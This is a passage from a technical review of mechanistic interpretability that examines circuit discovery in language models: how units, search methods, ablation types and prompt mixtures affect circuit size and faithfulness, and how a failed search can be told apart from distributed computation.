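| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The first version of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, used seven models and concluded that circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent, but that ablating one task's circuit harms a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit does. Li and Subramani later added neurons to the analysis.

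Which units the circuits contain explains part of the result. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 units, of which 26 are MLP layers. The top 10 per cent is 24 units, and with integrated gradients at least 20 of these are MLP layers on average for every task. Any two such circuits share most of their units, and switching off nearly every MLP layer would ruin almost any task, so the test could hardly have found task-specific circuits in this model. In the two Llama models, however, heads make up more than half of each circuit and the gap is still close to zero.

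Ablating the RelP circuits reduced the model's accuracy by only 11 per cent beyond the reduction from ablating a random set of the same size and type, compared with 56 per cent for integrated gradients. Because ablating a RelP circuit does so little damage to its own task, the circuit can't have a large specificity gap. The two search methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), less than the 0.56 overlap between the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks.

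Li and Subramani also ablated the units that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this did no more harm to the task itself than to the others. The exception was addition, where ablating its units cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

A shared unit needn't do the same work on every task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a shared head responds to different facts on different tasks, and that its output affects later components differently. An MLP layer's role can vary even more, since two tasks can use different neurons within it. The neuron circuits support this explanation, because they hardly overlap between tasks, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Much of the apparent sharing therefore comes from the size of the units.

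### A few hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

The low consistency of the neuron circuits could mean that each prompt uses different neurons, or it could result from the cut-off. The top 10 per cent in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons per prompt, and if most of them have tiny effects, noise will largely determine which ones are included. Li and Subramani also tried smaller shares, down to 1 per cent, and neurons remained much less consistent than heads and MLP layers. But 1 per cent is still about 2,400 neurons, which may be far more than some behaviours need.

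*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora and colleagues, reports much smaller neuron circuits. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four types of sentence. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others, using mean ablation and the logit difference between the two verb forms. About 200 neurons, or 0.04 per cent of those in the model, were enough for a nearly perfect recovered fraction and complement score.

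This result depends on what counts as a neuron. Earlier comparisons with learned features used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. A neuron's output vector generally has a non-zero value in almost every coordinate, so a single neuron appears as small changes in thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues ablated the neurons' activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. As in the two-neuron example, but now in a real model, describing the same layer in different coordinates changed the size of the circuit.

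The architecture gives an independent reason to prefer the activations as units. A non-linear function acts on each activation separately, so mixing them would change what the layer computes. The coordinates of the output are not singled out in this way.

The search method also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. RelP closed the gap and used one backward pass through the model instead of ten. The behaviour had looked more widely spread than it was because integrated gradients ranked the neurons poorly.

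The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons, with all the attention heads left on, whereas the IOI circuit counts heads and leaves the MLP layers on. Counting edges gives a much larger circuit. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover more than 80 per cent of the behaviour, which is too many for anyone to read as a wiring diagram.

Individual neurons can nevertheless have large effects that people can interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changed the strength of each group's activations. Five groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. One neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state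 on most of 50 similar questions. Even so, they consider a reasonably comprehensive circuit too large for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group neurons.

### Learned features and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of features:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ, and most strengths are zero on any given token. The error e is what the features don't reproduce. There can be many more features than neurons, so this is not just a rotation like the one from h₁ and h₂ to u and v.

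Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features in 2024. In their standard evaluation, an error term can join the circuit as another unit if its attribution score is high enough. This keeps the comparison with the original model fair, because discarding the error would change the model. But an error term is a vector with as many numbers as x and counts as at most one unit, so the unit count understates the size of a feature circuit with many error terms.

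Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with learned features in Gemma 2 2B. The features left between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept the unexplained part of each activation at its value on the clean prompt, so no ablation removed any information it carried.

The average circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, yet removing either kind did about as much damage, and both were about equally specific to their task. However, the selection rule favoured smaller feature circuits. For neurons, Li and Subramani kept 10 per cent of the whole set, or about 24,000 per prompt. For features, they kept 10 per cent of those that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The feature circuits were therefore about 8 to 22 times smaller before any ablation. A fair comparison would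 need to measure the damage from removing the best 226 neurons. Arora and colleagues compared neurons and features across a range of circuit sizes on subject–verb agreement, and found that neurons did as well as features.

The features were also only slightly more consistent than neurons. On average, 17 per cent of a prompt's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. Dictionaries with four times as many features didn't improve consistency on the three tasks tested.

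The IOI results show one reason for the low figures. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. That is plausible, since the names differ too, but each prompt's own set was at least four times as large as the common set, which may account for some of the drop in probability.

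### Attribution graphs and their scores

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model by substituting the learned features of a cross-layer transcoder for the original model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a small 18-layer language model, a transcoder with 10 million features produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

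To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. This corrected version gives the original model's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. An attribution graph shows how tokens, features and errors in this version influence each other and the output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't explain where their influence comes from.

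Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on these errors. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence between nodes along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token rather than an error node. Each step moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share of the node's total input. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output.

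Suppose the output depends on feature 2, which depends on feature 1, which depends on a token, and 20 per cent of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because it counts only the influence that passes through all three steps without coming from an error.

On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter paths probably explain much of the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

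These scores are easy to confuse with the ones from ablation experiments:

| Score | How researchers get it | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered fraction | Ablate everything outside the circuit | 1 |
| Complement score, often called completeness | Ablate the circuit | 0 |
| Replacement score | Follow paths through the graph for one prompt | 1 |
| Completeness score of a graph | Average the inputs in the graph for one prompt | 1 |

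A completeness of 0.8 is good for an attribution graph but would be bad in the ablation test. The graph scores use absolute values, so positive and negative influences can't cancel as they do in the recovered fraction. They also don't involve ablating the original model, so they measure how much the features cover, not whether the circuit works by itself.

A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, this gives something close to a size curve:

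| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The curve has no sharp bend. Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 12 points, and the next 82 nodes add 13 more. The curve is closer to the long-tailed case than to the concentrated one, even though the units are learned features and the graph covers only one prompt. The default setting keeps 55 nodes here, and Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of thresholds as arbitrary.

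### When the graph leaves out the mechanism

A companion paper applies the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. The method worked well enough to be useful in these cases, but Ameisen and colleagues also found many prompts on which their graphs were "essentially useless", usually because the important step lies in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors.

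The features can also split a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features tended to become less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers grouped related features by hand, so the number of boxes in their simplified diagrams partly depends on how they grouped them. A finer division isn't automatically better, as in the earlier example where splitting one part made an unnecessary part count as necessary.

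Cross-layer features can also make a circuit too short. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders gave a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the single-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

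Experiments on the original model only partly support the graphs. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers disturbed both the original model and its corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers.

Researchers also disagree about whether the extra training is worthwhile. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than neurons, but they selected neurons by activation strength and set the weaker ones to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test tracing influence through all the neurons. Their own neuron circuit for the Dallas question has groups that match those in the companion paper. They used a different model, so the match shows that neurons can give a similar account,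 but not that the two circuits are the same.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the model so that its parts fit the units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. For several simple tasks, they found the smallest circuits they could in a sparse model and in a dense (ordinary) model with comparable pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the rest of the network couldn't compensate for their loss.

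The ratio applies at a fixed standard of accuracy, since Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they wanted by adding edges. Because the two models have comparable loss, the dense model's larger circuits aren't simply a result of it predicting text better. The comparison doesn't show that sparsity has no disadvantages, because it leaves out what it takes to bring a sparse model to that loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes such models as keeping only some language-modelling ability.

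The 16-fold difference is compatible with both views. Being distributed may be a property of the model, since the two networks predict text about equally well and researchers divide them in similar ways, yet one needs far more parts. But the dense model could also have an equally compact mechanism that is spread across its neurons, and sparse training may only align such a mechanism with the units. In the two-neuron example, sparse training would favour putting u into a single neuron, because that takes fewer connections.

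It also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of model with bridges, which are linear maps between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse one. They train the bridges and the sparse model together so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. A good bridge shows that the sparse model's features are present in the dense model in some form, but not that the dense model computes them by the same steps. To show that, researchers would have to translate a small circuit into the dense model, ablate it there, and check that doing so disrupts the intended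 behaviour and little else.

### Would better units make every circuit small?

Several results suggest that better units and rankings make circuits smaller. Moving from MLP outputs to neuron activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better ranking reduced them further. Cross-layer features shortened long chains of near-duplicate features. In each case, the behaviour had looked more spread out than it was.

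Addition is the best evidence for the opposite view, because it involves thousands of neurons and learned features haven't reduced it to a handful of units. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent on sums of numbers below 100. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. Before that, separate features track the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues note that their features may not be the most concise way to divide the computation, so a shorter description is still possible.

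The dispute is partly about whether a circuit describes one prompt or a whole task. A model might store 1,000 capital cities using one feature for each country and one for "name the capital". Each prompt would use two of these features, but the circuit for the whole task would contain all 1,001. Better units couldn't shorten that circuit much, because 1,000 unrelated pairs can't be described more briefly than by listing them. If researchers kept only the features that recur on half of the prompts, as Li and Subramani do, the circuit would contain the "name the capital" feature and none of the country features. We should expect low consistency across prompts on a task like this, even with perfect units. Low consistency is more surprising for addition, where one rule determines all the answers.

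The size of the circuit also depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In various models, a small subgraph of mostly early-layer nodes could reconstruct the most probable part of the output distribution. A behaviour that concerns only the top few answers may therefore look compact in a model that needs many more nodes to reproduce its full output.

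Nobody can check every possible set of units to confirm that a behaviour stays spread out in all of them, and the trick with the final residual stream would refute that claim immediately. A testable version covers only units that researchers fix in advance and use for many behaviours. It would be wrong about addition if such a set of units gave a circuit that worked across different sums, had only a few dozen parts including error terms, and passed ablation tests in the original model.

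The view that better units will reveal small circuits is harder to refute, because its supporters can always blame the current units. Li and Subramani's finding that learned features are hardly more consistent than neurons counts slightly against this view, but the finding comes from one model, and the features left up to half of the variance unexplained in some layers. Features that leave almost nothing unexplained would provide stronger evidence. If the circuits for addition stopped shrinking as the features' errors fell towards zero, or shrank only because the number of edges grew, it would be hard to keep blaming the units.

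## Telling a failed search from distributed computation

Suppose that researchers search for a circuit, keep the best 5 per cent of the edges and recover 40 per cent of the behaviour. They might conclude that the model spreads the computation over many more parts. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The search found nearly the best circuit of its size.
2. The ablation removed information about the task and did no other damage.
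3. The units suit the behaviour.
4. All the prompts call on the same mechanism.
5. Another sample of prompts would give about the same score.

If any of these is false, the score can be low even though a few parts do nearly all the work on each prompt.

### Comparing searches at equal size

The simplest way to expose a poor search is to find a better circuit of the same size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives a clear example for GPT-2 small. The researchers wrote seven versions of IOI and kept 5 per cent of the edges with three search methods. They then measured the recovered fraction on new prompts of the same version:

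| Version of IOI | Edge attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Measuring every edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, either order | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Indirect object named first | −0.12 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Subject named first | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Passive sentence | −0.52 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Extra sentence in the middle | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Three names | −0.85 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| "Person X" instead of a name | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

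The last column shows that IOI doesn't need far more than 5 per cent of the edges, although someone who had only the first column would conclude that it does. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used 200 prompts to measure every edge and 600 for the other methods, but we expect fewer prompts to be a handicap. The first column is also hard to reconcile with *MIB*, where edge attribution patching did very well on IOI in the same model. Different prompts or a different way of ranking the edges might explain this. Either way, a method that does well on one test won't necessarily find a good circuit on the next.

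A circuit found on other prompts can also reveal a failed search. With integrated gradients, the circuit found on prompts with an extra sentence scored 0.56 on those prompts. The circuit found on prompts that name the subject first had the same number of edges but scored 0.89 on the prompts with an extra sentence. The first search therefore missed a much better circuit.

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods have different weaknesses. Edge attribution patching and integrated gradients both rely on gradients, and even measuring every edge directly can miss redundant edges if researchers ablate them one at a time. Trained masks are a useful addition because they adjust all the edges together. Measuring every edge is practical for GPT-2 small but not for a model with 8 billion parameters, which has roughly a million edges, so researchers can be less certain that a search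 found a good circuit in a larger model.

Random circuits provide a lower baseline. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built each one by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit reached a chosen size. The published IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. That couldn't happen in the earlier example of 400 equal parts, where any 90 per cent of the parts recover 90 per cent of the behaviour, so the model's edges don't all contribute interchangeably to IOI.

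If a searched circuit is no better than a random one, the edges may all contribute equally, or the search may have ranked them badly. Researchers can tell which by directly measuring the effects of a few hundred edges. If the effects vary widely, the search ranked the edges badly.

### Why no search can guarantee the best circuit

The number of ways to choose 5 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small has about 2,800 digits. An algorithm might not need to try them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of circuit discovery are NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of these in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

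Their proofs concern networks made of MLP layers, with neurons as the units. Many of the problems stay hard even when some feature of the network or circuit, such as its depth, is small (W[1]-hardness). The proofs also rule out several kinds of approximation, so settling for a nearly optimal circuit doesn't generally make the search easier. Some less demanding questions about circuits have fast algorithms.

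These worst-case results mean that a poor result from a fast search doesn't prove that no better circuit exists. They don't show that searches fail on trained language models, and the IOI scores above show that a simple search can succeed.

Additive behaviours are an exception. If contributions add up and researchers know each one, they can find the best circuit of k parts by sorting the contributions and taking the k largest. Interactions make the search difficult, for instance when two parts have no effect alone but a large effect together. Evidence that a behaviour is additive is therefore also evidence that a simple search was good enough. One example of such evidence is that the recovered fraction and the complement score add up to 1 for many divisions of the network.

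If a behaviour is additive, k of its parts can't recover more than k times the largest single contribution. This limit is a much stronger argument for distributed computation than a series of failed searches, because it also covers circuits that nobody has tried.

### Damage from the replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can lower a score, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts a value that makes later components respond as if the prompt were a different one, or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. Only the drop caused by deletion reflects what the ablated part contributed.

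Suppose a part outputs 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half. The model's output is this number, and we measure damage as the average squared error. Replacing the part's output with the mean, 10, gives an error of 1. Replacing it with the value from another randomly chosen prompt gives the right number half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so the average squared error is 2. Zero ablation gives an error of 101. All three replacements remove the same information, so any damage above 1 comes from spoofing.

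Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the part set to a, and L measures the difference between them. In the example a* is 10, but in a network with non-linear steps it needn't be the mean, so Li and Janson look for it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it could be, and none of those does less damage than a*.

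Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI:

| Other replacement value | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33% |
| Value from a random other IOI prompt | 18% |
| Value from a matched prompt with different names | 89% |

With the first three replacements, most of the measured damage was spoofing. Matched prompts did much better, which supports their common use. For whole circuits, however, Li and Janson report that optimal ablation does much less damage than matched prompts do. This fits the earlier suspicion that disturbances accumulate when a test ablates nearly the whole network.

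Shi and colleagues found another sign of this kind of damage. Ablating the published IOI or greater-than circuit did more harm than ablating the whole model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. A likely reason is that a fully ablated model processes one consistent, though wrong, prompt, while a partly ablated model processes a mixture of two.

Researchers whose circuit scores 40 per cent can therefore repeat the test with optimal constants, fitted on separate prompts. If the score rises to 80 per cent, spoofing probably caused most of the shortfall. If it stays near 40, spoofing is an unlikely explanation, provided gradient descent found good constants. A large rise isn't conclusive either, because thousands of fitted constants could put the circuit into a state that suits the task but never occurs in the intact model.

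When the type of ablation changes, it is best to repeat the search as well as the test. Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation helps determine the task, so the best circuit under one ablation may not be the best under another.

### Unsuitable units and mixed prompts

If the units are unsuitable, the circuit should become much smaller when researchers repeat the search with different units chosen in advance. This happened when researchers used neuron activations instead of MLP outputs.

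Mixed prompts are harder to notice. For example, a dataset might contain 20 equally common types of prompt, and a model might have 400 parts, with a separate group of 20 parts for each type. On any prompt, the 20 parts in its group each contribute a twentieth of the behaviour and the other 380 do nothing. Averaged over the dataset, every part contributes 1/400, so a circuit of n parts recovers n/400 whichever parts it contains. The size curve is the same straight line as for 400 parts that all contribute equally to every prompt, although 20 parts are enough for any one prompt.

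Scores for single prompts can distinguish the two cases. A circuit made up of one complete group recovers 100 per cent on one prompt in 20 and nothing on the rest. If all 400 parts contribute to every prompt, a circuit of 20 parts recovers 5 per cent on each. The average is 5 per cent in both cases.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested whether searches merge separate mechanisms in practice. One experiment combined addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits with 5 per cent of the edges had these recovered fractions:

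| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the combined circuit, 28 per cent of the edges belonged to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit. It was therefore mostly a union of two circuits, but this was not apparent from its scores. Merging worked less well with plain edge attribution patching, where the combined circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

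The same thing could happen within a single task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of circuits across four tasks and three models, with each pair covering two versions of the same task. They found the circuits with integrated gradients and kept 5 per cent of the edges. They then ran each circuit on the other version's prompts and counted a failure if it fell short of that version's own circuit by more than the expected sampling noise. On IOI, circuits worked in both directions for 3 of 21 pairs, in one direction for 14 and in neither for 4. Over all four tasks, they worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in one for 86 and in neither for 7.

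If one circuit works on another circuit's prompts but the reverse fails, the first may include the second's mechanism and something more. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts that name the subject first scored 0.55 on prompts that name the indirect object first, close to the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. The indirect-object-first circuit scored only 0.52 on subject-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for their own circuit. The scores from measuring every edge had the same asymmetry, so poor gradient estimates can't fully explain it.

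Circuits failed to transfer between names and letters ("Person X") in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, however, the circuit for names still scored 0.56 on letters, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.30, compared with 0.026 expected for random circuits of this size and 0.58 for two circuits found on separate halves of one version. The circuits for names and letters look more like variations on one mechanism than two unrelated mechanisms.

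When researchers don't know the types of prompt in advance, they can group prompts by which edges seem important for each, then search for a circuit within each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this grouping mostly separated the two versions. However, the resulting circuits had clearly different strengths in only four of the seven, compared with two for random groups, and on the other pairs the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The method is therefore useful for finding large differences, but a failure to find groups is weak evidence that all the prompts use one mechanism.

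Researchers also need to test each group's circuit on new prompts from that group, because when a group is small, a search can find a circuit that fits its prompts by chance.

### How far scores and circuits move

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change across repeats of the whole search. They used edge attribution patching and its variants on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the main experiment, they drew 100 samples of prompts with replacement from the original dataset (the bootstrap) and found a circuit for each. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts.

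They report the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers:

| What they changed | Average circuit error | Standard deviation of the error, as a share of the average | Average edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.44 | 12% | 0.56 |
| New datasets | 0.30 | 9% | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.15 | 13% | 0.80 |

The order of the rows is surprising, because we would expect a new dataset of the same size to change the circuit at least as much as a bootstrap sample. The rows also cover slightly different tasks, since subject–verb agreement had no paraphrases.

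The errors varied much less than the circuits did, and this gap was even larger when Méloux and colleagues changed the search settings. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, five of seven settings gave a circuit error of 0.69. None of these five circuits explains IOI, since each disagrees with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts. Two of them, with 6 and 9 edges, have only one edge in common despite their equal error.

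The argument for distributed computation requires the score to be stable across repeated searches, but the circuit can vary. In the example of 400 equal parts, measurement noise determines which 20 parts a search keeps. Two of these circuits share one part on average, so their overlap is about 0.03, but both recover exactly 5 per cent of the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This standard is sensible for claims about particular edges, but an evenly spread behaviour would fail it however carefully researchers measured it.

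Sampling noise and poor estimation also need different remedies, because averaging over more prompts reduces noise but doesn't correct an estimate that is wrong in the same direction each time. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If the two are equal, 600 prompts give a standard error of 4 per cent of the average. A consistent error of this kind, rather than noise, is therefore probably why edge attribution patching did so badly on IOI with 600 prompts when measuring every edge did well with 200.

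For a fixed circuit, the sampling error of the score is usually modest. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* resampled test sets of 200 prompts and measured the difference between two scores for the same circuit. The 95th percentile of this difference was typically 5.6 percentage points and at most 21.9. These figures exclude one version of entity binding, where the 95th percentile was about 122 points because the full and the fully ablated model had nearly the same score, which made the recovered fraction almost meaningless. Unless a task has this problem, a score of 40 per cent is therefore unlikely to become 85 per cent on new test prompts. Repeating only the final test isn't enough, though, because a different sample can also lead the search to a better or worse circuit.

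### Statistical tests of small circuits

Shi and colleagues ask directly whether circuits behave as we would expect if a small part of the network did all the work. They wrote three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis that should hold for an ideal circuit, and applied them to six known circuits. A circuit passes if the data don't lead them to reject the null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
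|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model's score on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the scores are statistically independent of the full model's | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit usually changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would | Both Tracr circuits, induction, docstring |

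The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit both come from very small transformers.

Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit can pass when there are too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

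Failing the equivalence or independence test doesn't show whether the circuit is poor or the behaviour is distributed. A circuit with 90 per cent of the contributors to an additive behaviour would score slightly below the model on nearly every prompt, so it would fail the equivalence test. It would generally fail the independence test too, because the remaining 10 per cent still contribute to the full model's score.

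A more basic problem with the minimality test is that it assumes a random path contributes nothing to the behaviour. Shi and colleagues measure how much an irrelevant edge matters by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one of the new edges. If every edge in the network contributes equally, the new edges matter as much as the old ones, and the test labels all of them unnecessary.

### The opposite inference

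Researchers may also conclude from a low score that their method is bad. That is reasonable if another method finds a better circuit of the same size, or if they know that someone built a small circuit into the network. Otherwise they are assuming that a good small circuit exists. In the example of 400 equal parts, none does, so even a perfect search gets a low score.

Researchers who assume a small circuit exists may also keep changing the method, metric and ablation until one combination gives a high score. With enough combinations, some will score well by luck or because the test is lenient. Choosing the combination on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another corrects for luck, but a lenient test can still inflate the score.

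A small circuit that recovers the behaviour on new prompts and under several ablations refutes the claim that the behaviour needs many parts, although the rest of the network may also be able to produce it. Failed searches can't establish that claim, however many there are. It needs positive evidence, such as measured contributions that add up, none of them large.

### Planting a distributed mechanism

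Testing networks whose mechanisms are known to be distributed would be the best way to learn what a score of 40 per cent means. The known circuits in Tracr models and in *InterpBench* are compact by design, so they don't serve this purpose.

One simple way to build a model with distributed computation is to take a model with a compact circuit and replace an important attention head with 20 copies, each with its output divided by 20. The copies add up to the original output, so the model behaves exactly as before. All sets of the same number of copies are interchangeable, so researchers can measure the best possible score for each number of copies without a search. Weighting the copies unequally, for instance in proportion to 1/rank, would give a long-tailed version.

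Duplicating attention heads tests searches, ablations and scores, but it's a poor test of the choice of units, because adding the copies together recovers the original head. For a harder test, researchers could train networks as Gupta and colleagues did for *InterpBench*, but with different targets. To create an additive mechanism, they could ablate a random fraction of the chosen parts during training and require the logit difference to fall by the same fraction. For redundancy, they would ablate one of two groups of parts and require the output to stay the same. For a mixture, they would assign each type of prompt its own group of parts.

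If every network performed the same task with the same accuracy, researchers could run the usual searches and compare the scores for each kind of planted mechanism. Training might still produce an unplanned mechanism alongside the planted one, so they would have to check the trained networks with interventions that they hadn't used in training. The results would apply to real models only as far as the planted mechanisms resemble natural ones. But they would show, for example, whether edge attribution patching gives the same score for 400 weak contributors as for a compact circuit that it fails to find.

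### A circuit that scores 40 per cent

Return to the circuit that recovers 40 per cent with 5 per cent of the edges, and assume that the model is GPT-2 small, so the circuit has about 1,625 edges. The following results, with invented numbers, would favour each reading:

| Check | Favours a small circuit that the first test missed | Favours many contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Other searches at the same size | One recovers 85% | All recover 38–45%, including trained masks |
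| Random circuits | The first circuit is no better than random, but measured effects vary widely | The first circuit is clearly better than random, and measured effects shrink gradually |
| Optimal constants | The score rises to 80% | The score stays below 50% |
| Other units, chosen in advance | A few dozen units recover 90% | The circuit stays large |
| Single prompts | Near 100% on some and near 0 on others | Near 40% on most |
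| New samples, with a new search each time | Scores from 20% to 85% | Scores from 35% to 45%, even if the edges change |

A complement score near 60 per cent would fit additive contributions, and one near 100 would suggest a substitute for the circuit elsewhere in the network. If the score is near 0, the circuit probably lacks something it depends on, and adding a few edges might raise the recovered fraction sharply.

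Real results will often be mixed. Suppose that measuring every edge finds a better circuit of the same size, raising recovery from 40 to 55 per cent, and that using optimal constants for the ablation raises it to 62 per cent. Suppose also that recovery on individual prompts is about 95 per cent for a third of them and about 45 per cent for the rest. Of the original shortfall of 60 percentage points, 15 came from the search and 7 from the ablation. Nearly all of the remaining 38 come from the two-thirds of prompts with lower recovery.

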